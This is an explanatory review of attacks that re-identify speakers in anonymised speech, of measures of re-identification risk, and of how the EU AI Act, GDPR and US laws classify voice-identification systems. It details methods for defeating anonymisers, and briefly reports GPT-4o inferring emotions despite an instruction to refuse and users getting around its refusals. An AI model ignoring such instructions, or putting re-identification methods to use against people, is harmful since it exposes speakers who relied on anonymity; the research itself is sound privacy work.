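The DAST attack brought the equal error rate (EER) of the anonymisation system T10-2 down to about 7%, not far from the roughly 4% on unprotected speech. T10-2 had looked like the best all-round system among those with an EER above 40%.

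T10-2's high score in 2024 probably came from the faulty training data its team supplied, which did not match the test recordings. Arefeen and colleagues' network had an EER of 24.7% when trained only on those data, compared with 8.5% when trained only on the output of the eight converters. Using all of T10-2's data in the third stage also gave a slightly worse result than using a tenth of them.

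Arefeen and colleagues suggest that some of the eight converters resemble T10-2. That resemblance may have helped, but Bakari and colleagues' results suggest that the data mattered too. One of their networks for non-timbral cues had an EER of 14.4% without training on T10-2's output, while their networks that did train on it had 29% or more. They propose that T10-2 is unusually good at hiding non-timbral habits, which is hard to reconcile with the success of a network built to use them.

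An attack that appears later works just as well on speech that is already public. Anyone who published recordings in 2024 because T10-2 had scored 40% could not now protect the copies that others had downloaded.

### The stronger attacker of 2026

For the fourth VoicePrivacy Challenge, the organisers replaced their standard attacker with one based on DAST. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) reports the new attacker's results on four baselines kept from 2024.

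| System | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected speech | 4.6% | 3.91% |
| B2 | 4.5% | 4.71% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.85% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.33% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.28% |

B4 used to look safer than B3 but now looks less safe. Only B5 still passes the 20% threshold, and no baseline passes 30%.

The two columns use different sets of trials. In 2026, the organisers added pairs of a woman and a man to the same-sex pairs of 2024, which raised the number of different-speaker pairs from 20,653 to 40,807. If an anonymiser leaves the speaker's sex audible, the new pairs are easy to reject, which lowers the EER. But the new pairs can't explain most of the fall, because DAST's EERs were slightly lower on the old trials (15.7%, 13.8% and 19.2% for B3, B4 and B5).

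*LiveAnon* (2026), which describes an anonymiser for live speech, reports error rates for the 2024 and 2026 attackers separately because the attackers differ. *Listen to the Features* (2026) evaluates another new anonymiser with the official 2026 tools. Readers comparing such papers need to check which attacker was used, since the same recordings can give an error rate of 34% with one attacker and 21% with the other.

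Teams in the 2026 Challenge had until 30 June to submit their results. The organisers planned to present the outcome at a workshop in Sydney alongside the Interspeech conference.

### Two odd results in other languages

The 2026 Challenge also has a track in which one system must anonymise speech in French, Spanish, English and German. Of the organisers' three baselines, BM1 and BM3 had the most surprising error rates.

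| Language | Unprotected speech | BM1 | BM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.51% | 2.49% | 46.53% |
| Spanish | 4.86% | 1.74% | 45.66% |
| English | 4.75% | 3.67% | 22.69% |
| German | 11.39% | 1.57% | 47.26% |

BM1, a voice converter similar to B1, had an average EER of 2.37%, compared with 5.54% for unprotected speech (the average the plan gives, though its four figures average 7.13%). Speakers therefore seemed easier to recognise after anonymisation than before. BM1 can't have added information about the speakers, because its only source of information about them is the original recordings. An attacker with those recordings could also run them through BM1 and attack the result, so the best possible attack on the originals must be at least as good as the best attack on BM1's output.

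Miao and colleagues do not explain the result, but it is probably due to how the attacker was trained. They tuned a separate version of the attacker on BM1's output in each language. If the attacker they used on unprotected speech was not similarly tuned on French or German recordings, its error rate was too high. The 11.39% for unprotected German speech would then reflect the attacker's lack of training on German.

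BM3 transcribes speech with Whisper, then generates new speech from the transcript with an artificial voice and newly predicted timing and pitch. Its average equal error rate (EER) of 40.5% passes the highest threshold, 40%. But emotion recognition on its output was no better than guessing, with an unweighted average recall of 24.8%, compared with 25% for guessing and 78.9% on unprotected speech. Speech recognition software also got about one word in five wrong. The organisers rank systems by their average EER across languages, so a system could qualify for the 40% group with an English EER of 22.7%.

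The low English figure needs another explanation, since BM3 treats all four languages the same way. Its output can retain little of the speaker except the words, and the recordings are again audiobooks. The attacker's WavLM component was trained mostly on English, and its second stage of training used English audiobooks. It may therefore recognise a book or its vocabulary in English but not in the other languages. If so, the 46% or 47% elsewhere would partly reflect the attacker's limited training in French, Spanish and German. An attacker with more training in those languages could test this.

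### Whether the attacker knows too much

These results all assume an attacker who has the anonymiser and is willing to spend a lot of time on the attack. A relative who wants to know who left an anonymous voice message is unlikely to anonymise 360 hours of audiobooks and train a network on them. One can reasonably object that tests with a semi-informed attacker overstate the danger most people pose.

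Champion's thesis, *Anonymizing Speech*, argues that this semi-informed attacker is nevertheless the most realistic, because people should anonymise their speech before it leaves their device, and an attacker can obtain the same software they use. The thesis also describes a stronger, fully informed attacker who knows the exact settings used for each recording. *VoxAnon* (2026) excludes that knowledge as unrealistic when the target voice is chosen at random, and treats the semi-informed attacker as the worst case. Cryptographers similarly assume that an opponent knows the method but not the key.

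Anonymisation looks much safer when tested against a less informed attacker, but that protection lasts only while attackers stay uninformed. Against B4, the standard attacker had an EER of 47.8% when it compared ordinary enrolment recordings with anonymised ones. A WavLM network trained on B4's output had an EER of 14.5% with the same anonymiser and test speakers. The recordings contained identifying clues in both tests, and an attacker could learn to use them by downloading the software and training on its output.

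DAST also weakens the objection about effort. After its first two stages, an attacker only needs to run the enrolment utterances through the anonymiser, as a lazy-informed attacker does. In Bakari and colleagues' tests of this kind of attack, the standard network had EERs of 45% or more on every system except T10-2, while DAST had EERs between 18% and 31% on the same six systems. Arefeen and colleagues released the trained model, so other attackers don't have to repeat the most demanding part of the work.

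Real attackers may have information that the official attacker lacks. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* points out that they can exploit any clue or resource they find. They might know when a message arrived, or have a list of likely senders. But they would need at least one recording of the person they suspect, which they may not have. The tested attackers were also trained on audiobooks like those in the test, so an attack on phone calls could be much less accurate, even with full knowledge of the anonymiser.

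*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) proposes adding carefully designed noise to a person's ordinary recordings so that attackers can't use them to re-identify the person's anonymised speech. When an attacker anonymises one of these recordings to use as an enrolment utterance, the noise disrupts the anonymisation, and the result no longer matches the person's anonymised speech. The method is meant to work against any verification network. But it can protect people only if the recordings an attacker finds already contain the noise, so it would not help with an old interview or voicemail.

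## From error rates to the risk for one person

An equal error rate (EER) alone doesn't give the probability that an attacker will identify a particular speaker, which also depends on how many people could have been speaking and how much of their speech the attacker has. Šterns, Bäckström and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* that the EER was designed for authentication and doesn't measure how confident an attacker can be about one person.

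### What a single match is worth

Suppose a clinic with N patients receives an anonymous message, and each patient is equally likely to have sent it. An employee compares it with a recording of one patient, and the verification system declares a match. At the threshold where both error rates equal e, the system does this with probability 1 − e if that patient sent the message and with probability e if someone else did. The probability that the patient sent it is therefore

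P = (1 − e) / ((1 − e) + (N − 1)e)

With an EER of 5%, a match has about a 68% chance of being correct in a clinic with 10 patients and a 1.9% chance in a clinic with 1,000. In the larger clinic, comparing the message with every patient would produce about 50 false matches besides the true one. With an EER of 25%, typical of a good attack on anonymised speech, the chances fall to 25% in the small clinic and 0.3% in the large one.

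An attacker can make each match more reliable by setting a stricter threshold. Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, tested this on the anonymiser B5 with 30 anonymised recordings of each known speaker. One attacker averaged the embeddings of the 30 recordings and compared the average with a new recording, which gave an EER of 36.3%. Another compared the new recording with each of the 30 and kept the closest match, which gave 35.1%.

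The two attackers differed greatly at a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000 different-speaker pairs, even though they look equally weak. Averaging found 0.18% of the true matches, and the closest-match method found 18.8%. By the same reasoning as above, a match at that threshold in a crowd of 1,000 would be right about 2% of the time with averaging and 65% with the closest match.

These figures are rough. The test had about 50,000 different-speaker pairs, so five false matches determine the threshold. The researchers also anonymised every recording four times and do not describe excluding comparisons between copies of the same recording. Any such comparisons would favour the closest-match method.

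### How evidence accumulates

A patient who sends many messages gives an attacker many chances. With an EER of 25%, a match is three times as likely if the suspect is the speaker (75% against 25%), and a miss is a third as likely. Twenty utterances by the suspect produce 15 matches and 5 misses on average. If the utterances are independent, the evidence multiplies to

3¹⁵ × (1/3)⁵ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

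In a crowd of 1,000, the odds before any comparison are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 59,049 gives odds of about 59 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

| Utterances | Average matches and misses | Strength of evidence | Probability, crowd of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 6 and 2 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 12 | 9 and 3 | 729 | 42% |
| 16 | 12 and 4 | 6,561 | 87% |
| 20 | 15 and 5 | 59,049 | 98% |

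Luck matters too. With 13 matches and 7 misses, which is not unusual, 20 utterances give only 42%.

Utterances by one person are not fully independent, so 98% is an upper estimate for an attacker who only counts matches and misses. If a system confuses two similar voices once, it will probably do so again, so repeating the comparison adds little. *VoxTubeS* (Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. The researchers anonymised YouTube recordings in several ways and attacked them with a verification system trained on ordinary speech. Against one anonymiser, the attack had an EER of 26.8%. At that rate, the calculation would give more than 99.9% for 30 independent utterances in a crowd of 1,000. But the attack picked the right speaker only 17.5% of the time, which is still 175 times the 0.1% expected from guessing.

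Stronger attackers need less speech. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) trained three verification systems on the output of the anonymisers B3 and B5, then tried to match 4,949 Common Voice contributors within crowds of 21 to 22,024 people. With one utterance, most speakers were almost never matched correctly. With five, most were matched correctly in all 55 attempts. The attackers did better than the table would suggest, partly because they used the exact similarity between voices, which a count of matches and misses discards. Microphones may also have helped, since many contributors probably made all their recordings on one device.

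### Singling out and linkability

*Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that account for the size of the crowd. The paper starts from a 2014 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body on European data protection. Under that opinion, data are anonymous if nobody can single out a person's record, link records about the same person, or infer further information about the person.

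*Linkability* is the probability that an anonymised recording resembles its true speaker more than it resembles anyone else in a set of N known speakers. Random guessing would succeed 1/N of the time.

*Singling out* is the probability that an attacker can write a rule that fits exactly one person in the anonymised data, even without knowing who it is. The rule here is that a recording's similarity to a chosen reference voice must exceed a threshold, which the researchers set so that the rule fits one person in N on average. A random rule that fits each person with probability 1/N isolates exactly one of them with probability

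N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) ≈ 37%

so 37% is chance.

The researchers tested the anonymiser B1 on Common Voice. An attacker trained on B1's output linked single utterances to the right speaker 77% of the time among 20 people and 21% among 10,000. For unprotected speech, the figures were 82% and 35%. The EER hardly changed with the size of the crowd, because it is calculated from pairs. With more utterances per person, linkability on anonymised speech reached 96% and singling out 99%. Both are slightly above the best scores on unprotected speech, so a stronger attack on unprotected speech was probably possible.

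A singling-out score near 37%, the level expected by chance, doesn't show that speakers are safe. On single unprotected utterances, the score fell from 57% to 38% as the crowd grew. Yet with 10,000 candidates, an attacker could still link 35% of such utterances to the right person, 3,500 times the rate expected from guessing.

Linkability assumes that the true speaker is among the candidates, but a real attacker may not know whether this is so. Neither measure accounts for what the words reveal. The French data protection authority, CNIL, validated the framework, but the paper sets no score below which speech counts as anonymous and leaves that threshold to depend on the use.

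*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Miao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the EER does not reflect these legal criteria, but keeps it as the Challenge's only privacy measure. The multilingual test sets have between 18 and 42 speakers per language, too few to show how linkability changes in a large crowd.

### Similarity rank disclosure

*Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* proposes a measure, in bits, of what an attacker learns from an imperfect match. The method ranks N known speakers by their similarity to a recording, notes the true speaker's position, and repeats this for many recordings. If the true speaker comes in position j with probability p_j, the disclosure is

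ε_j = log₂(N × p_j)

Guessing puts the true speaker in each position in a list of N people with probability 1/N and discloses 0 bits. Each bit doubles the probability that the person in a given position is the speaker, so about 10 bits are enough to pick one person out of 1,000. The published formulas have a sign error, but this version reproduces the results.

*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to the seven systems from the Attacker Challenge, using 40 speakers and attackers trained on each system's output. The table shows four of the systems. The "Ranked first" figure would be 2.5% by chance.

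| System | EER | True speaker ranked first | Average disclosure | Maximum disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% | 0.52 bits | 2.35 bits |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% | 0.14 bits | 1.60 bits |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.03 bits | 0.88 bits |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 3.12 bits | 4.79 bits |

T8-5 and T10-2 have practically the same EER, but the attacker identified speakers 15 times as often with T10-2. Chandra and colleagues present this as a weakness that the EER did not reveal, but they also changed the test by pooling the enrolment and trial recordings. They suspect that T10-2's team had left the enrolment recordings effectively unprotected, so that these no longer resembled the anonymised trial recordings. Pooling the two sets avoided the mismatch. An EER calculated on the pooled recordings might also have revealed the problem, as the EER of the DAST attack did.

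In this test, the maximum disclosure is how much the attacker learns when the true speaker ranks first, averaged over everyone, so it doesn't describe the most exposed person. Measuring that person's exposure requires repeating the ranking for each speaker separately, as Bäckström and his co-authors did in the original study. In telephone conversations among 11,696 people, pitch alone disclosed about 1 bit on average, but some speakers appeared to be perfectly identifiable from it. Each person's results rested on few recordings, so some of these extreme cases may be due to chance.

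Bits from different features can be added only if the features are independent, and pitch and sex, for example, are not. The measure also depends on the attacker, just as much as the EER does. When Chandra and colleagues used embeddings from a network trained only on ordinary speech, B4's average disclosure was 0.02 bits instead of 0.26.

### The people behind an average

An anonymiser that leaves one patient in ten fully recognisable and fully protects the other nine could have the same average linkability as one that leaves everyone slightly exposed. Dufour and colleagues found results closer to the first case. In each of their 18 combinations of anonymiser, attacker and amount of speech, many speakers had a linkability near 0 and many others had one near 1.

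The exposed people varied across the 18 combinations, so there was no fixed group to warn. The researchers called speakers "easy to link" if they scored in roughly the top quarter for a given combination. Only 5 of the 4,949 speakers were easy to link in all 18, but 86.9% were in at least one. Likewise, 166 were hard to link in all 18, and 92.4% were in at least one.

Much of this variation comes from the amount of speech, since most people were hard to find from one utterance but easy to find from five. But changing only the anonymiser also changed most of the list of exposed speakers, and changing only the attacker had a somewhat smaller effect. So a patient whose voice was safe in one test can't assume it will be safe against another attacker.

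### Traits that remain when identity is hidden

To measure how much anonymised speech still reveals about traits such as age and sex, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed the Soft Biometric Leakage Score (SBLS). Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025), in *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, define it as

SBLS = 0.4 × P_attr + 0.4 × P_assoc + 0.2 × P_subgroup

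Each part runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best for privacy. P_attr measures how badly a ready-made classifier infers traits from anonymised speech. P_assoc is high when the classifier's guesses share little information with the true traits. P_subgroup is high when the worst-protected group, such as young men, is still well protected and protection varies little between groups.

In *Beyond EER*, Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026) applied the score to five anonymisers from a US intelligence research programme. The table gives results for four of them and for unprotected speech. The sex and accent columns show the AUC. For sex, this is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

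| System | EER | Sex | Accent | SBLS (sex and age) | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 27.8% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 24% |
| RASP | 38.9% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 44% |
| SHADOW | 45.4% | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 37% |
| PHORTRESS | 49.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 70% |
| Unprotected speech | – | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.46 | – |

SHADOW hid identity well but revealed sex almost as clearly as unprotected speech. PHORTRESS hid both, but transcription software got most of the words wrong, so the speech was of little use.

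The combined score, P_attr, makes leaks look smaller than they are, so the separate results for sex and age are more informative. Unprotected speech scores 0.46 instead of 0, mainly because the classifier is poor at judging age even from an unaltered voice. SHADOW reveals the speaker's sex almost perfectly but still gets about half the maximum score, because P_attr averages sex and age.

Some scores also changed between the two studies, and neither study explains why. On a set of telephone recordings with the same 223 speakers and 2,983 segments, SHADOW scored 0.87 in 2025 and 0.54 in 2026, and RASP fell from 0.85 to 0.63. The scores of the other three systems hardly changed. The teams may have submitted new versions, or the researchers may have corrected an error.

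A ready-made classifier is a weak attacker, like a verification system that was never trained on anonymised speech. Tsaprazlis and colleagues trained simple classifiers on B5's output and report that the classifiers recognised sex and accent almost perfectly. But the researchers had chosen the replacement voices by sex and accent. If the sex and accent matched the original speaker's, the classifiers may have recognised traits of the new voice that the researchers had kept on purpose.

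### How traits narrow a crowd

Traits that remain after anonymisation make a weak voice match much more informative. Suppose the anonymised message could come from any of 1,000 patients. Knowing the sender's sex leaves about 500, an age band that covers a third of patients leaves 167, and an accent shared by one in 20 leaves about 8. With an EER of 25%, one match then gives a 30% probability that the matched patient is the sender, compared with 0.3% without the traits. The 30% figure is somewhat too high, because people who share a sex and an accent are harder to tell apart, and the guesses about sex, age and accent could each be wrong.

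Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, counted how many people such profiles single out. Of 72 celebrities described by sex, age band, accent and profession, 28 (39%) had a combination that no one else in the group shared. This is unsurprising with 1,044 possible combinations for 72 people, and the share would be lower in a large crowd.

They also tried to identify the speakers from profiles that classifiers had inferred from one anonymised utterance. The attack correctly identified 18% to 29% of speakers when it compared these profiles with ones inferred from ordinary recordings, against 1.4% for guessing. Comparing them with the speakers' true traits instead raised the rate for B5 to 42%. But that attack required all four traits to match, and the classifier got the age band right for only 36% of B5's recordings, so the rate should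 not have exceeded 36%. The success rates may exclude recordings whose profile matched nobody. They are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work, though Vauquier and colleagues had left out inference partly because they considered such an attack "highly unrealistic today".

An attacker can link recordings without guessing the speaker's traits correctly, as Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson point out in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* If a classifier always mistakes one anonymised woman for a young Scottish man, the mistake can link her messages. The SBLS can't detect this because it compares guesses with people's true traits and doesn't check whether the same person gets the same guess each time.

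## How present law classifies systems that can identify people

Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk class depends mainly on what its provider intends it for, and much less on how accurately it can recognise people. The provider is the company or other body that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. When a clinic buys a transcription service, for example, the seller is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

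### The purpose test

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. This includes the context and conditions of use. A system is high-risk if its purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including biometrics, employment and law enforcement. (Separate rules cover products such as lifts and medical devices.) Providers may sell high-risk systems, but they must assess and reduce the risks, ensure accuracy and make human oversight possible.

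The most detailed official reading of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

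Suppose the documents for the clinic's transcription service describe only turning speech into text. The service wouldn't become high-risk if a researcher trained a probe that usually identified the speaker from the model's embeddings. Using the service to identify patients would be misuse. The Act calls misuse that a provider could expect "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and defines it as outside the intended purpose.

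Hidden abilities matter more once a system is high-risk for some other reason, because its provider must then document foreseeable unintended outcomes and risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission also treats components as a single system if they together influence a decision about someone. A company that combines a speech recogniser and a language model to rank job applicants would therefore have a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. It should then consider what the recogniser reveals about applicants' voices. A company that sells the same recogniser as dictation software would not have this duty.

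### Dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change in the full text and shows that the definition of intended purpose and the biometric entries in Annex III stayed the same.

Duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but now begin on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly, except that providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore launch a high-risk voice product in 2026 and avoid the duties as long as it didn't significantly change the design. The exemption for existing systems doesn't apply to the practices that Article 5 bans. Most of those bans, including all the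 biometric ones, have applied since 2 February 2025.

### Rules for biometric systems

The Act defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission includes voice among these characteristics. The data don't have to be able to identify anyone, so an embedding of a patient's voice might qualify even if it revealed only the patient's mood. Whether a rule applies then depends on the system's purpose.

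| Purpose of the system | Treatment under the biometric rules |
|---|---|
| Identify people from a database, without their active involvement | High-risk; police may do this live in public places only in exceptional cases |
| Confirm that people are who they claim to be | Not high-risk |
| Infer race, religion or beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Banned, with exceptions for labelling datasets and for law enforcement |
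| Infer ethnic origin, health or genetic data | High-risk |
| Infer sex or age | Not high-risk |
| Infer emotions or intentions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |

### Identifying a speaker

A remote biometric identification system is defined as one whose purpose is to identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with data in a reference database. The Annex III entry for these systems omits the words "intended to be used", which appear in the other two biometric entries, but this makes little difference because the definition already refers to purpose. The Commission confirms that a system falls outside the definition if its purpose is not to establish identity. A transcription model with a latent ability to recognise speakers therefore falls outside the definition, and the related police ban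 does not apply to it.

The database condition is hard to apply to audio language models. GPT-4o named public figures using connections between voices and names that it had learned in training, without comparing their voices with stored recordings. The Commission considers a reference database indispensable and expects the system to compare a person's data with every record in it. A model's weights contain no such records. On this reading, a company could advertise an assistant that recognises celebrities by voice and still fall outside the entry. One could argue that the weights are a kind of database, since the Commission accepts one made by transforming biometric templates from the internet, but its examples involve software that searches an index or collection, which GPT-4o did not do.

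Someone who supplies a reference recording is more clearly covered. The Commission accepts that a database can hold one person's data, and in a police example it treats a single audio recording as a database. Suppose a company sells software that identifies who left an anonymous voice message by comparing it with recordings of employees. Engineers would call each comparison speaker verification, but the legal exception for verification probably wouldn't apply. It covers systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and an anonymous caller hasn't claimed an identity.

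Active involvement requires people to take part in their own identification, for example by stepping in front of a sensor or speaking to log in to a bank account. Knowing about the system is not enough. The classification of a meeting assistant could therefore depend on how it is used. Participants are taking part if they record short clips of themselves so that the software can label their contributions, but probably not if the organiser uploads old recordings of them without their knowledge.

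The Commission places systems that only anonymise personal data outside the high-risk entry, so a voice anonymiser should not be covered. An attack on anonymised speech tries to re-identify the speaker, and it uses enrolment recordings much as the definition describes. Researchers can build such attacks because the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but a company that sold one as an investigation tool would probably be selling a high-risk system. The Act also exempts many open-source systems, but not high-risk ones.

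People acting in a purely personal capacity have none of the duties of a deployer. This applies to someone who uses an audio model at home to work out who left a voicemail, however accurate the model is.

### Inferring traits from a voice

The AI Act's high-risk entry for biometric categorisation covers only sensitive traits, which the Commission takes from Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 of the AI Act already bans inferring most of these traits from biometric data, so only ethnic origin, health and genetic data are left in the high-risk class. Income, education and social class are not on the Article 9 list, so the entry does not cover them.

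This list bears little relation to what models can infer. Sex is the trait they infer best, and the open models in the *HearSay* benchmark could nearly always identify it, yet a system for inferring sex is not high-risk under this entry. A system intended to judge health would be high-risk, although no model in the benchmark did so better than chance. Unreliable systems are still worth regulating, since someone can lose a job or insurance because of a false guess about illness.

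Accent is harder to classify because it can suggest ethnic origin or show only that someone grew up in Glasgow. The Commission discusses software that compares an asylum seeker's speech with reference samples to establish where the person comes from. It does not count this as remote identification, but refers readers to the entries on categorisation and migration. The difference between race and ethnic origin matters even more, because inferring race is banned while inferring ethnic origin is high-risk. The Commission gives no test for telling them apart in its explanation of the categorisation entry.

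A transcription model with a latent ability to infer health would not be covered, because its purpose is transcription and the Commission requires the sensitive trait to be the system's output. Whisper's embeddings may contain signs of a speech disorder, but the model's output is a transcript. An assistant that gave worse answers to callers who sounded ill, without ever classifying them, would likewise not be covered.

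Other rules may still cover the resulting decision. GPT-4o's promotion recommendations varied with the voice even though the words were identical. An employer's system for deciding promotions is high-risk under the employment entry, whether or not it infers anyone's sex. In the United States, He and colleagues point to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion or sex.

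Providers can exempt some listed systems from the high-risk class, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) states that systems that profile people can never be exempted this way. A system that infers callers' health from their voices would probably count as profiling, so its provider couldn't use the exemption.

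### Emotion recognition

An emotion recognition system is meant to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission's examples include call-centre software that infers from tone, pitch and volume whether customers are satisfied. Such software counts whether or not it can identify them. Detecting a whisper or a raised voice is not emotion recognition, but inferring anger from the raised voice is. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, but software that detects pain from a patient's voice might fall under the categorisation entry, because pain concerns health.

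The marketing of a voice assistant can therefore affect its class. Advertising that the assistant notices when callers are frustrated gives it the purpose of recognising emotion, while advertising better recognition of pitch and pace describes only features of the sound. The Commission adds that AI companions, which it does not generally treat as high-risk, may become so if their providers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

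The workplace ban applies to use as well as sale, so an employer can break it with a general assistant that was not sold to infer emotions. He and colleagues showed how easily this could happen in a simulated law office, where GPT-4o labelled speakers' emotions despite an instruction to refuse. They doubt that developers can reliably make models ignore emotional cues, and so question whether regulators can enforce the ban. Enforcement is hardest when a model uses such cues unprompted. An employer who wants only a meeting summary is not using the system to infer emotions, even if a speaker's angry tone influences the summary.

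### When a general assistant becomes high-risk

The purpose of a general assistant is harder to state than that of a transcription service. Under the Commission's draft, an assistant's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" if the provider's materials present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The assistant is then high-risk, particularly if its capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

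Commentators disagree about how much this changes. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, reads the paragraph literally and thinks it overturns some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) states only that the purpose of such a system "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Slaughter and May, two other law firms, also write "may", though both warn that a simple disclaimer might not help. The Commission wrote "will", so Smith is closer to the text. But the rule applies by default rather than always, because it covers only providers that have failed to exclude high-risk uses properly.

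Lawyers at DLA Piper argue that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by deciding what it is for. They also think the Commission's paragraph creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to what the provider intends. Under Article 25, a user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but this assumes that the original provider had already set a purpose.

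How this disagreement is resolved determines who has to comply. Suppose an insurer uses a general voice assistant to listen for signs of illness in callers. If the assistant's purpose didn't include this use, the insurer has changed the purpose and takes on the provider's duties. If the purpose already included every high-risk use, the insurer hasn't changed it, and the developer was already the provider of a high-risk system. Developers would then have to meet the requirements before selling the assistant, and before they know how each customer will use it.

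The July amendments give developers another reason to exclude high-risk uses explicitly. When a customer becomes the new provider, the original provider must normally hand over documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The customer might then have to assess the assistant's hidden abilities without help from the company that knows most about them.

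The Commission's paragraph sets requirements for a provider's materials but doesn't require the model to refuse excluded requests reliably. A developer could therefore avoid the presumption by stating in every document that its assistant must not identify speakers, even if users could get around the assistant's refusals as easily as GPT-4o's.

One of the new bans depends on what a system can do. From 2 December 2026, providers may not offer systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with another purpose if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use them to produce such material and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Lawmakers did not adopt a similar rule for identifying people or inferring their traits.

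### Voice recordings under privacy law

The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act and regulates what organisations do with personal data. A clinic's recordings of its patients are personal data regardless of what the transcription model can infer from them. The stricter rules in Article 9 depend on the kind of data and, for biometric data, on why the organisation processes the data.

Under the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition. Speaker embeddings from a transcription model might meet the GDPR's condition, since a probe can often identify the speaker from them. But Article 9 gives biometric data special protection only when the purpose of processing is to uniquely identify someone. A clinic that only wants a transcript has no such purpose. If an employee began matching anonymous messages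 to patients' voices, the purpose and the applicable rules would change, even if the recordings and the model stayed the same.

Article 9 of the GDPR lists "data concerning health" without specifying a purpose. In one of the Commission's AI Act examples, a system detects early signs of disease from the way patients walk, and the Commission treats that inference as health data. A model that inferred depression from a caller's voice should likewise produce health data. An unintended ability to infer health could therefore create GDPR duties as soon as the model output such an inference, even if the AI Act did not classify the model as high-risk.

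According to He and colleagues, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get a person's informed written consent before collecting a voiceprint and allows people to sue for statutory damages. People file hundreds of suits under the act each year. Many concern facial recognition, and the plaintiffs allege that machine learning models store the geometry of their faces.

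He and colleagues argue that a model able to identify people from audio may store voiceprints in a similar way. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it showed that GPT-4o had learned to connect some voices with names, but not that the model contained a separate record of each voice. Transcription models do produce a separate set of embeddings for each recording, but the company running the model doesn't use them to recognise anyone. Most speech recognisers produce voiceprints if the term covers anything from which someone could identify a speaker, but a latent ability is not enough if a voiceprint has to be made to recognise people. A meeting assistant that separates speakers by voice is at greater legal risk than plain transcription under either definition, because it has to compare voices.

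The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closer to a test based on what is possible. As He and colleagues quote it, the act covers voice recordings from which a voiceprint "can be extracted", a phrase that does not require a company to intend to extract one. Almost any clear recording of a patient's voice would seem to qualify.

### Identification from written words

Investigators could try to identify the author of a fraudulent message by typing rhythm or word choice. The European Commission gives identification by typing rhythm as an example of remote biometric identification if the software compares the rhythm with stored samples. In the Commission's view, analysing the content or style of typed text to judge an article's tone is not based on biometric data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) similarly covers voiceprints but expressly excludes "writing samples".

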